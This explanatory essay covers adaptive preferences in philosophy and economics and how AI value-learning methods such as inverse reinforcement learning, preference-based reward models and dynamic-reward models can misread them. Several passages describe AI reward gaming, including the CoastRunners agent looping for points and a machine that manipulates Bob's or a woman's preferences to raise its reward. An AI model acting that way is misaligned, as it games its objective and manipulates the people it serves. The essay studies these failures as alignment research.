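# Adaptive preferences and learning human values from behavior

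## What are adaptive preferences, and how do machines learn what people want?

An adaptive preference is a preference that a person forms or changes in response to a narrow set of options, so that the person wants what is available or stops wanting what is not. The standard example is Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes, in which a hungry fox cannot reach grapes high on a vine, decides that they are sour and no longer wants them. Philosophers and economists have argued since the early 1980s over how far such preferences are evidence of what is good for a person. The question now also arises in artificial intelligence, where researchers have developed methods of *value learning*, by which a machine infers what people want or value instead of being told it in full. Many of these methods use people's choices as evidence.

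### Elster's fox

The term "adaptive preferences" comes from Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist. In the orthodox picture of action, a person brings preferences to a situation and the situation supplies the constraints. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, argued that the constraints may shape the preferences too. His immediate target was the kind of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy what individuals want. He points out in the title chapter, "Sour grapes" (reissued 2016), that by this standard keeping the fox from the grapes causes no loss of welfare, since the fox thinks them sour anyway. Yet the fox thinks them sour only because it expects never to eat them, so that preference can hardly justify the exclusion that produced it.

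Elster had a second objection to the same theory. If people's preferences adapted without limit, any arrangement would satisfy them, so the advice to satisfy preferences would give no guidance. The philosopher Richard Holton, who sets out both objections in a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, says the fable does not quite fit the idea it illustrates. The fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour, and better information would correct that mistake. It would not help a fox that had simply stopped wanting grapes, because that fox would not be mistaken about them.

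For Elster, a change in preferences is adaptive when a blind causal mechanism, which he calls a drive, brings desires into line with what is possible without the person noticing. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* traces the process to cognitive dissonance, meaning here the pain of holding desires one cannot fulfil, and treats Elster's mechanism as one of several forms of adaptation. People also sometimes want a thing more because they cannot have it, and Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, calls these preferences counter-adaptive.

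People can also fit their wants to their circumstances on purpose. A Stoic or a Buddhist who works at wanting less acts on a *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences or about the processes that change them. Elster calls this character planning and does not object to it. He says adaptation like the fox's tends to remove more desire than the circumstances require, and usually makes people think less of the options they can't have. A planner can reduce wants only as much as necessary, and usually does so by learning to think better of the available options.

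These are tendencies, though, and Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never finds a criterion that reliably separates adaptation from planning. Being causal doesn't distinguish adaptation, because planning has causes too. Being unconscious doesn't either, because hunger and the wish to sleep are also rarely planned, and nobody finds them suspect. A third possibility, that meta-preferences guide the planner and lower drives guide the fox, has counterexamples in both directions. A perpetually hungry person might consciously cultivate a taste for cheap food so as to eat more of it. In a case Colburn takes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, an oppressed wife wants her desires to be obedient, and this higher-order wish leads her to unconsciously suppress her reluctance to wash the dishes. Colburn proposes that the real mark of adaptation is covert influence,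 meaning that the preference has an explanation of which the person is necessarily unaware. The fox, for example, could hardly go on finding the grapes sour if it knew that it did so only because they hang too high.

Learning from experience also differs from adaptation. Someone who moves from a city to a village because rents have risen, and after some years prefers the village, may have found out what village life is like. The new preference is then based on the qualities of the village, whereas an adaptive preference would be based on the belief that the city is out of reach. Elster's test is whether the preference reverses when the lost option returns. If cheap flats appeared in the city and the person preferred the city again, the fondness for the village was adaptive. Someone who had learned to prefer the village would still prefer it.

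### Sen on deprivation

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen found the same phenomenon in the measurement of poverty. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) asks whether economists can judge a person's living standard by pleasure, desire or choice. He describes someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with that life. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable, but says it cannot show that this person is doing well. He considers desire no better a measure, because people need some hope and courage to want things. The "hopeless destitute" and the "tamed housewife" may desire very little, so fulfilling their desires does not show that they live well.

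Elster's fox really has stopped liking the grapes, whereas Sen's downtrodden may still value what they have stopped desiring, and only fear of disappointment keeps them from desiring it. A person can therefore want none of the things she would value "on serious and fearless reflection".

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) applied the argument to how households divide food, medical care and work between women and men. Someone with no prospect of change can sensibly limit her desires to what seems feasible, since this spares her frustration, but it also helps the inequality last. Sen writes that unequal orders often survive by "making allies out of the deprived", so the absence of protest is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. He thought these attitudes could change. He cites Zarina Bhatty's study of women in Allahabad who made beedis, a crude kind of cigarette. Most of them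 said that their families treated them better because they earned, and a substantial proportion felt that they should have an independent income. This fits the idea that people come to want more when they have more options, though the study does not establish that earning changed what the women wanted.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applied the argument to machines. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes Sen's remark that a person who has had a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than people who grew up in better circumstances. Gabriel's reference list gives the source as *On Ethics and Economics*, a book of lectures first published in 1987. The citation itself gives 1999 and page 45, so a reader could mistake it for *Development as Freedom*, Sen's well-known book of that year. The remark therefore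 dates from the same years as the Tanner lectures and the household paper, and is part of the same dispute about utility as a measure of well-being.

Sen also used survey evidence that writers on the subject often repeat. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, health workers surveyed a rural area near Calcutta. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949), published for the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health, appears to contain the results. Sen reports that widows complained of far less illness than widowers did, and he took the gap as a sign that the widows had grown used to poor health. His reading is plausible, but it is impossible to tell from questionnaire answers alone whether the widows were resigned or healthy, and the two groups may have differed in age.

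The inference needs evidence about how women fared that does not depend on what they said, and Sen's 1987 paper has some. Less developed countries had about 97 women for every 100 men, compared with about 106 in Europe and North America. He calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if it had matched the average African ratio. These figures describe whole populations in the 1980s, not the widows of one district four decades earlier. They make it more likely that people can suffer hardship without reporting it, but they do not confirm the Singur comparison.

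### What is wrong with such a preference?

Suppose a widow in poor health says she is well and asks for nothing. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with her preference.

Elster objects to how an adaptive preference forms. He says it lacks autonomy, which is for desires what judgment is for beliefs and doesn't depend on what the desire is for. Desires acquired through conformity can be admirable without being autonomous, and Elster sees no way to rule out a spiteful desire being autonomous. On this view, the widow's contentment is suspect if resignation produced it without her noticing, even if it does her no harm. But Elster admits he cannot say what autonomy is. He lists processes that undermine it, including adaptation, conformity and the obsession with novelty, and treats the desires that remain as autonomous. Colburn objects that this is circular, because one has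 to know what is bad about those processes before listing them. His own explanation is that covert influence keeps a person from deciding for herself what to want.

Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader look instead at what the person accepts. Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, starts from a list of central capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be something of value, such as living in good health. In her view, a person's contentment with less than a decent minimum of these is no reason to leave things as they are. Khader also considers circumstances. She is concerned with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions unfavorable to flourishing, and that might change if the person had better conditions and a chance to reconsider. On either account, one can say what is wrong in the widow's case without reconstructing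 her psychology, because she is ill and illness is bad for her whatever she has come to think of it. But somebody has to supply the standard of a good life, and the widow may not share it. An outsider applying such a standard can easily overrule people he has merely misunderstood, which is one reason Khader insists on deliberating with the people concerned.

Donald Bruckner, Dale Dorsey and Elizabeth Barnes deny that adaptation by itself discredits a preference. Nearly everyone adapts. Teenagers who realize they will never play professional football take up ambitions they can achieve, and nobody thinks less of those ambitions. Bruckner holds that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference separates these from the rest. Dorsey argues that adaptation itself explains nothing, so whatever is troubling in the hard cases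 must have another source. Barnes notes that many disabled people say they are content with their lives. In her view, observers who attribute this to adaptation have usually already assumed that disability makes a life worse, when the testimony is evidence about whether it does.

That is a strong objection to quickly concluding that someone's preference does not count because she had few options. It helps less with the widow, because her appraisal of her own preference may come from the same resignation as the preference itself. If so, asking her to endorse it adds little.

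### Learning values from choices

Economists have long worked with choices partly because anyone can observe them. A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer infers from a person's choices. In the mild version Sen describes, choosing x when y is available means that x has higher utility for the chooser. More demanding versions use choices between lotteries to estimate how much higher. Sen thought this approach confused choosing with benefiting, since people also act for the sake of their country or a great-aunt.

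Computer scientists express the same idea with a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward, and the machine learns by trial and error which behavior yields the most. In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the machine starts with a record of a person's behavior. Given assumptions about how the person chooses, it infers a reward function that would explain the record. Gabriel takes his definition of IRL from a 2000 paper by the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who described the task as extracting a reward function from "observed optimal behaviour".

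A single choice shows how this works. Let A be the *option set*, the alternatives a person can in fact choose from at a given moment, and let R(x) be the reward of outcome x. If she chooses optimally and picks x, then

R(x) ≥ R(y) for every y in A.

If a commuter can take the train, the bus or a bicycle and she takes the train, the machine infers that R(train) ≥ R(bus) and R(train) ≥ R(bicycle). She does not own a car, so none of the inequalities from her choices involves driving. More choices add more inequalities, and the machine looks for a function R that satisfies them all. In tasks with many steps, it compares whole courses of action by the total reward each would bring.

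Researchers turned to learning from behavior because specifying objectives directly kept going wrong. Russell illustrates the problem with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. In the racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximize its score went round in circles indefinitely, scoring well but never finishing the race. It is very hard to write down an objective that covers everything people care about, and a powerful optimizer will exploit whatever the designer left out. Learning from observed behavior seems to offer a way around this problem. Engineers have used IRL to teach a robot arm a task from an expert's demonstrations, and others have proposed learning the preferences of large numbers of people from big datasets. In a cooperative version by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, the machine infers people's goals from their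 behavior and helps achieve them.

Gabriel grants that the approach uses data the machine can get and lets the machine respond in real time, including when it acts too fast for anyone to direct it. But he says the approach still requires moral judgment, because someone has to decide whose behavior the machine should learn from, and the people it observes could be mistaken.

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also infer values from choices. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to a large number of such verdicts. Then they adjust the model so that it produces answers with higher reward. A common assumption is that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

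1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b)))).

A person is equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal rewards, and becomes more likely to choose the higher-reward answer as the gap between the rewards grows. The option set is the pair of answers the developer shows them.

All these methods treat what people choose as evidence of what they want, and use what they want to guide what the machine should do. A person who has had few options may have come to want only what those options contained. Her choices will then reveal an adapted preference, and a machine that learns from them may infer a reward function that scores her present situation highly and gives little weight to the things she has stopped wanting. If the machine then acts for her, it will try to provide what she learned to accept through deprivation. Gabriel warns that such a system would be acting on data that "reflects entrenched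 discrimination", even though it had worked as its designers intended and learned what she prefers.

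## Can a machine tell from choices that a preference is adapted?

A machine that learns from the choices of someone with few options can go wrong in two ways. It may treat an option she never had as one she turned down, and infer that she dislikes it. Or it may identify her options and current preference correctly, but miss that she acquired the preference because for years she had no alternative. A correct list of her options would fix the first mistake but not the second, because in the second case the machine is already right about her options and what she now prefers.

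### A worked example

Researchers usually model people as choosing well but not perfectly. If r(c) is the reward of option c, the probability that a person picks c from the option set C is

P(c | C) = exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. With two options and β = 1, this is the formula that developers of language models use for pairs of answers. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option almost every time.

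Suppose a woman can do fieldwork or sewing, but not nursing, because her family cannot pay for the training. The machine wrongly includes nursing in its list of her options. It records 20 of her choices of work, and none is nursing. If all three were available and she liked them equally, the chance of such a record would be (2/3)^20, or about 0.0003. If nursing were worth 2 units less to her than the other two, the chance would be about 0.27 (with β = 1). The record therefore favors the second explanation by about 900 to 1, and the machine infers that she likes nursing less. With the correct option set, the chance of a record without nursing is 1 however much she likes it, so the 20 choices contain no information about whether she wanted to be a nurse.

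Then a charity pays for the training, so she can become a nurse. But by now she has adapted, and sewing has a reward 2 units higher for her than nursing. She and a woman who always preferred sewing by the same margin would each pick sewing over nursing with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88% of the time. Any record of choices between the two jobs is equally probable for both women, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds that a preference is adapted rather than lifelong. A thousand more choices would improve the machine's estimate of the gap in reward but would not show how the gap arose.

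### Getting the options wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In the paper's opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye, and she never notices the cheaper, fuller packet. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

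Their experiments used simulated people in four small grid worlds. The simulated person crossed a grid of 20 by 20 squares, and her reward depended on whether she reached a goal, how much lava she crossed and how long she took. She demonstrated the best route in her option set. The robot then inferred her reward function twice, once from her real option set and once from a wrong one, and the researchers compared how well the two results served her true reward. They call the difference regret, which is positive when the wrong option set made the robot do worse. They ran 24 cases for each type of error.

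Median regret was zero for every type, because the robot's beliefs often shifted too little to change its route, but mean regret varied considerably. In the nursing example, the machine's list contains everything the woman can do plus something she can't. When the robot had a list like that and the person's best option was one the person had, mean regret was −0.04, so the error did no harm on average. When the best option was one the person lacked, mean regret was 0.228. It rose to 2.059, with a maximum of 24.7, when the person lacked the best option and the robot's list also left out some options the person had.

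In cases of that last type, the machine can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose the woman sews only to escape fieldwork, and the machine's list of her options is sewing, nursing and teaching. If she likes sewing least of the three, the machine will record her choosing it again and again, and will rank it first.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err toward assuming a large option set, so that the robot is less likely to overlook something the person can do. But this also adds things she can't do, and for deprived people those may well include what they would like best. The resulting mistake is also hard to notice. When a person picks something that is not on the robot's list, the robot can tell that its list is wrong and fall back on some safe behavior. The woman without access to nursing never does anything that the robot's model rules out, so her choices don't reveal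 the error.

The researchers drew most of their option sets at random, which they admit is unrealistic. In another test, they gave the simulated person a human bias: she considered only routes ending at the goal, and so ignored one that avoided the lava altogether. Regret in that test was 0.666. All their simulated people had fixed reward functions, so the figures measure the harm from a wrong option set, not any effect of adaptation.

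### Separating what people want from how well they choose

Even with the right option set, many reward functions fit the same behavior. A gap of 2 with β = 1 produces the same 88% as a gap of 1 with β = 2, so we can't tell from the woman's choices whether she cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares less and chooses carefully. Ng and Russell described a version of this problem, which they called degeneracy, in their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed optimal behavior and noted that a large set of reward functions makes the observed behavior optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is zero for everything and any behavior is optimal.

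Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the person's order of preference. If people chose optimally, an observer could remove much of the rest by watching them in enough different environments. But this works only if the reward function stays the same across environments, and when a person's preferences adapt to her environment, her reward function changes too.

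Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that people choose optimally. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behavior, biases included. A pair fits the person's behavior π when p(R) = π. Even an observer who knows π completely cannot recover R, because every R fits when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Whatever the machine does on the person's behalf, its regret will be at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behavior.

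When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and found that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. In the first, a person wants nothing and acts out π as a routine. In the second, she wants only to do whatever π prescribes at each moment, and does it. In the third, she wants the opposite and always picks what she wants least. In general, if (p, R) fits, so does a pair with the opposite planner and the opposite reward, and its program is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a woman who wants to sew from one who hates sewing and reliably acts against her own wishes.

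The result depends on a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that the sensible reading is more complex than the absurd ones rests on an informal argument. One objection is that people judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, or that moral values matter more than tastes. They think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand. A rule that a preference counts for less if it appeared only after the alternative vanished would be another such assumption. Designers would have to supply it because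 a machine could not learn it from the choices alone.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a case close to adaptation, in which machines alter people's behavior, for example through manipulative advertising. Suppose a person behaves differently after the interference. She may be rational throughout but now have a different reward function, or her reward function may be unchanged and she no longer acts on it. The same two explanations apply if poverty takes the place of the advertising. The woman who now sews may have stopped wanting to be a nurse, or she may still want it but have stopped acting on the wish, much as Sen thought the downtrodden may value things they no longer desire. Because both explanations fit everything she does, even a full record of her behavior before and after would not settle whether her preference changed.

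### People who are still learning what they like

One recent model does allow for a person whose choices shift over time. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a machine that watches someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. Russell is one of the paper's four authors. The model might seem to have room for adaptation, but it assumes a single true reward function, R*, which never changes. Only the person's estimate of it changes. If R̂ₜ is her estimate at step t, the main positive result assumes that

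‖R̂₁ − R*‖ + ‖R̂₂ − R*‖ + … + ‖R̂_T − R*‖

grows more slowly than T, so that her average error shrinks toward zero. The machine then works out the rewards from how often she has chosen each option, and the researchers prove a limit on how far off it can be.

This assumption misdescribes how an adapting person's preferences changed. It treats her later choices as more accurate, so if she drifts away from nursing, the model implies that she has discovered she never much liked it. The mathematics doesn't include Elster's distinction between learning about an option and adapting to its absence. The limit on the machine's error also holds only once she has chosen every option at least once, which can't happen if an option is closed to her.

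Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a negative result under a weaker assumption about the learner, which is that in the long run she does about as well on average as if she had always picked her best option. No method can then tell whether a learner who picks the same option every time likes it far better than the rest or is indifferent. The machine can learn which option to pick for her, but not how much she would mind losing the others.

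### The same difficulty in psychology

Psychologists faced a similar problem with an experiment Jack Brehm published in 1956. In the standard form of this "free-choice" design, people rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they placed close together, then rate or rank the whole set again. On average the chosen item rises and the rejected one falls, which psychologists call spreading. For half a century they took spreading as evidence that choosing changes preferences. The usual explanation is again cognitive dissonance. People feel discomfort over the good points of the rejected item, and they relieve it by thinking less of the item.

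Chen and Risen (2010) objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that stable preferences can produce the same pattern. Ratings measure preferences imprecisely, and a choice gives more information about them. If someone rates two pictures almost equally and then picks one, she probably liked it slightly more all along, and her next rating will tend to reflect that.

Their clearest illustration is an experiment by other researchers with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. Each child chose between two items, A and B, from a set of three that the child had seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected item B and the third, C. Only 37% of the children took B. The experimenters had expected 50% if preferences stayed the same, so they concluded that rejecting B had made it less attractive. But a child who picks A over B probably has one of three orders of preference: ABC,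 ACB or CAB. C comes ahead of B in two of them. Children whose preferences did not change would therefore take B only about a third of the time, which is close to the observed 37%.

To measure the problem, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Every student also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, but half chose after the second ranking, when the choice could not affect either ranking. In that group, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 1.75 places, compared with 2.20 in the group that chose between the rankings. The difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they picked. The averages were 0.94 places for those who chose after both rankings and 1.94 for those who chose between them, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance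 (p = 0.06). So at least some of the spreading in these experiments occurred because the choice revealed preferences the students already had, though the second experiment leaves open the possibility that choosing also changed their preferences.

Chen and Risen also offered a proof that stable preferences always lead to positive spreading on average. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is false as stated by constructing a model that satisfies its assumptions but can even produce negative spreading. The theorem holds when the two items start with identical ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Shi still agreed that the design was flawed, because an experiment meant to detect preference change should find none when preferences are stable.

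Later studies corrected the design. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 of them, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence that publication bias explained it. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences modestly. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) found no effect in a large experiment with lotteries for real money, but it tested a narrower case. One lottery in each initial choice was plainly better than the other, so participants gave up nothing they might have wanted and had little reason to feel the discomfort that the theory says changes preferences.

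Psychologists made progress on the question because they could control the choices. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), for instance, Sharot and colleagues had people choose blindly between holiday destinations, so that existing preferences could not guide them, and their ratings still changed. A machine that observes people's everyday behavior cannot control their choices in this way. It would also be wrong to bar a random half of a village's women from becoming nurses just to see how their ambitions change.

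### Evidence beyond present choices

Records of choices from before the constraint would help most directly. If the woman used to choose nursing whenever she could and now prefers sewing, something has changed in what she wants or in how she acts on it. To conclude that she adapted, the machine has to assume that nothing else changed her mind. She might have become good at sewing and come to enjoy it, or grown tired of night shifts. The machine must also assume that her earlier preference was not an adaptation to some older constraint. If nursing was closed to her from childhood, there are no earlier choices to consult.

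The machine could instead look at women of the same age and schooling who have always been free to train as nurses. If most of them choose nursing, perhaps she would have too. This assumes that she would share their tastes if she had had their options, which is doubtful if, for example, the families who pay for training also praise nursing at home. Adding earlier records would let the machine assume less. The two groups could start with different tastes, as long as those tastes would have changed in the same way had their options been the same. Even then, the comparison gives only a probability for any one woman. If 30% of the women who have every option prefer sewing, she might have preferred it with every option too.

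A third source is what she chooses long after nursing has opened. Elster's reversal test works only if adaptation wears off while someone is still observing her choices. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports a study in which people still rated holiday destinations higher three years after choosing them, provided they had made the choice themselves. Holiday preferences are very different from preferences shaped by poverty, but the finding makes it risky to assume a fast reversal. If the woman is still sewing after ten years, her preference may be an adaptation that lasted or a taste she would have had anyway. If she switches to nursing, she may have recovered an old wish, or she may have tried the work and found that she liked it.

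## When preferences change, which ones should the machine serve?

Even if a machine correctly inferred that the woman who prefers sewing had adapted to a life in which she could not become a nurse, it would still have to choose between her current preference and the one she might form if nursing were open to her. Russell (2019) discusses such choices in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (pp. 240–245).

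### Russell on current preferences

*Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides by Russell from about the same time, summarizes the three principles of his design for beneficial machines. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behavior. On page 241 of the book, he writes that such machines follow "the current preferences of current humans" rather than one idealized set of preferences or the wishes of designers who may be long dead. He is thinking of moral change. Few people today would want machines that enforced the preferences of ancient Rome, with its slavery and gladiators, and later generations may find today's treatment of animals just as repulsive.

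Following the woman's current preferences, though, means helping her sew. The rule keeps a machine from serving preferences people no longer hold, but a current preference may be left over from an old constraint.

Russell recognizes that preferences have causes. He suggests on the same page that children may constantly run some form of IRL on their parents and peers and adopt the preferences they infer. He does not take the idea further, but if it is right, a child can make the same mistake as a machine that assumes the wrong option set. A girl whose mother sewed all her life because nursing was closed to her may conclude that her mother liked sewing best, and come to like it best herself. If nursing had opened by the time the girl was born, her own options were never narrow, so her preference is, strictly speaking, not adaptive, and Elster's reversal test would not detect it. Yet she has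 it only because her mother could not become a nurse. Russell (2022) makes a political version of this point in *If We Succeed*, writing that culture and propaganda mold what people want to suit existing power structures.

In his slides, Russell lists "Plastic/adaptive preferences" among the features of real people that complicate his plan, but he proposes no remedy. For sadism, pride and envy, he proposes to "zero out" the preferences. So he is willing to disregard some preferences because of what they are for, but he offers no similar rule for preferences that formed under constraint. In these pages of the book, he mentions Elster only for a study of weakness of will named after Ulysses and the Sirens, and does not discuss sour grapes.

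Russell distinguishes between updating and changing preferences, which matters for adaptation. In a preference *update*, a person who was unsure what she liked finds out through experience. Russell's example is someone convinced that she hates durian who eats some by accident and finds it sublime. In a preference *change*, she comes to like something else without getting new evidence about what she likes. The extreme cases are drugs and brain surgery. Adaptation is a change in this sense, whereas the learning viewer in the model by Abdel Sadek and colleagues only updates.

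Russell describes two difficulties with changing preferences on page 242. The first is whether a decision should follow the preferences a person has when she makes it or those she will have afterwards. Doctors face this problem because people often change their minds about end-of-life care once they are seriously ill. The second is that a person seems to have no rational basis for changing her preferences on purpose. If she prefers A to B, she has reason to avoid an experience that she knows will make her prefer B, because she would then choose the option she now likes less. By this reasoning, the woman should turn down a trial week at a hospital if she expects it to make her want to be a nurse, and a machine that follows her current preferences should not arrange one.

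Ulysses knew the Sirens' song would change what he wanted, so he ordered his sailors beforehand to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he begged for. They were right to serve his earlier preferences. A machine has no such orders to follow when someone's preferences adapt without their noticing.

### Preferences about how preferences change

A machine that gets reward for satisfying preferences can get more by changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell thinks social media algorithms already do this by pushing users toward more extreme views, which make their clicks more predictable. Forbidding machines to change preferences at all would not work, because any useful household robot will change the preferences of the people who live with it.

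Russell therefore suggests, on page 243, that machines learn people's meta-preferences, including which processes of preference change they find acceptable. He focuses on processes because wanting a particular change often amounts to having the new preference already. Someone who says she wishes she wanted less cake already prefers a future with less cake but lacks the ability to act on that preference. A person can, however, approve of a process without knowing where it will lead. She may expect to develop better preferences by traveling widely, joining a community that takes many moral traditions seriously, or spending time alone to think. Russell calls such processes *preference-neutral*, meaning that one does not expect them to change preferences in any particular direction. He concedes that some readers may strongly disagree with the label. He adds that neutrality is not enough to make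 a process desirable, since people don't expect hitting themselves on the head to improve their preferences.

Russell contrasts these processes with nudges, in which an employer or government arranges choices so that people choose "better", for instance by saving more for retirement. Each nudge relies on a particular idea of a better life. He would prefer aids that show people the long-term consequences of their decisions. On page 245 he considers going further, through social and educational reforms, perhaps aided by machines, that would make people more altruistic and less envious. He finds this tempting, but advises "extreme caution" about engineering preferences on a global scale.

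### Testing the proposal on adapted preferences

Meta-preferences have causes too. The wife in Friedman's example, who wants her desires to be obedient, would presumably disapprove of travel and open debate because they might make her less obedient. A machine that respected her meta-preferences would keep her from the experiences most likely to undo her adaptation. Asking her to endorse those meta-preferences would add little, as with the widow who says she is well.

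The best reply is that adaptation can distort a person's preferences without distorting her meta-preferences. Giving up on nursing spares a woman the frustration of wanting it, but she gains much less by approving of the way poverty narrows people's wants. She may prefer sewing and still say that no girl should lose interest in a job because her parents could not pay for the training. Since Russell's machine starts out uncertain, it can treat her answer as evidence but not as final. This reply probably works for many people, though not for the obedient wife, whose meta-preference is part of her adaptation. It also requires the machine to ask, because a record of job choices contains almost no evidence about which ways of changing preferences a person accepts.

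Neutrality has a deeper problem. If many women lost interest in nursing because it was closed to them, then opening it to them will predictably make many of them want it. Elster's reversal test checks for this change. So as a machine becomes more confident that a preference is adaptive and would reverse, the step that would reverse it becomes less neutral by Russell's definition. A machine limited to neutral processes could widen people's options only when it could not predict which way their preferences would change.

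A defender of Russell can answer that we should judge whether a process is neutral by how it works, not by where it leads. A school that teaches both sides of a debate fairly is neutral even if the teacher can predict which side most pupils will take. Similarly, a machine could open nursing to the woman whatever it expected her to choose, and leave the choice to her. Inaction has no better claim to be neutral, because she will predictably go on preferring sewing if nursing stays closed.

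This answer seems right, but it gives up Russell's definition and requires someone to judge which processes are fair. Someone also has to decide which options to open, since a machine cannot open them all. Helping women into nursing instead of the army, for example, favors some changes over others. Russell's complaint about nudges therefore applies, in a milder form, to his own proposal.

### A model in which rewards change

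Carroll, Foote, Russell and two coauthors (2024) state the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions over time. At each step the world is in a state s, the machine takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. A fixed reward function scores each transition.

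Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers whatever affects how she scores the machine's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The probabilities now take the form

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

so an action can change the person as well as the world. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is optimal with respect to θ if it gives the highest expected total of R_θ over all H steps. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach.

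In the main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts him in an "influenced" state, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" one. Bob scores each action as follows.

| Bob's cognitive state | Machine shows conspiracy theories | Machine does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Never showing Bob the theories, even if he has come to believe them, is the optimal policy by natural Bob's scores, while always showing them is optimal by influenced Bob's scores. No policy is optimal by both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

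One might score each step by the preferences Bob has at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Always doing nothing then scores 10H over H steps. Always showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1). This is worse than doing nothing over two steps (0 against 20) but better over three (100 against 30), so a machine that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. This is a problem for Russell's rule, since real-time reward is the most literal way to follow current preferences as they change. Real-time reward could also lead a machine to cause adaptation. If a woman's wish to be a nurse were hard to satisfy and her liking for sewing easy to satisfy, the machine might score best by talking her out of wanting to be a nurse.

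Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and a machine can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she does not want the nudge, but once she has energy, she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would side with the later Diana and the earlier Bob. But the two problems are mathematically identical, so no general formula that uses only the states, probabilities and rewards can give both answers.

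### Four objectives for someone who has already adapted

The paper compares eight objectives. Four of them are real-time reward, final reward (which scores everything by the person's last preferences), myopic reward (which counts only the next step) and constrained real-time reward (which rules out any influence on how preferences develop). The other four bear more directly on adaptation. Carroll and colleagues mainly study influence by AI and mention Elster's adaptive preferences only in a survey of related work. Applying their objectives to someone who adapted before the machine arrived therefore goes beyond what they did.

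The woman can take Bob's place in the table. In her adapted state she prefers sewing. She scores the machine's help with nursing at −100, because she finds it an unwelcome disruption, and being left alone at 10. Help makes her want to be a nurse, and she then scores help at 100 and being left alone at −100. Without help she goes back to preferring sewing.

**Initial reward** scores every step by the preferences she had when the machine arrived. Since she had already adapted, leaving her alone earns 10H and helping her earns −100H, so the machine leaves her alone. If a cousin's example later made her want to be a nurse, the machine would still go by her old preference and withhold its help. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning her preferences every few years might not end the lock-in, because a person kept in one state may express the same preference again. Carroll and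 colleagues regard IRL as roughly equivalent to this objective, provided that giving demonstrations does not change the person.

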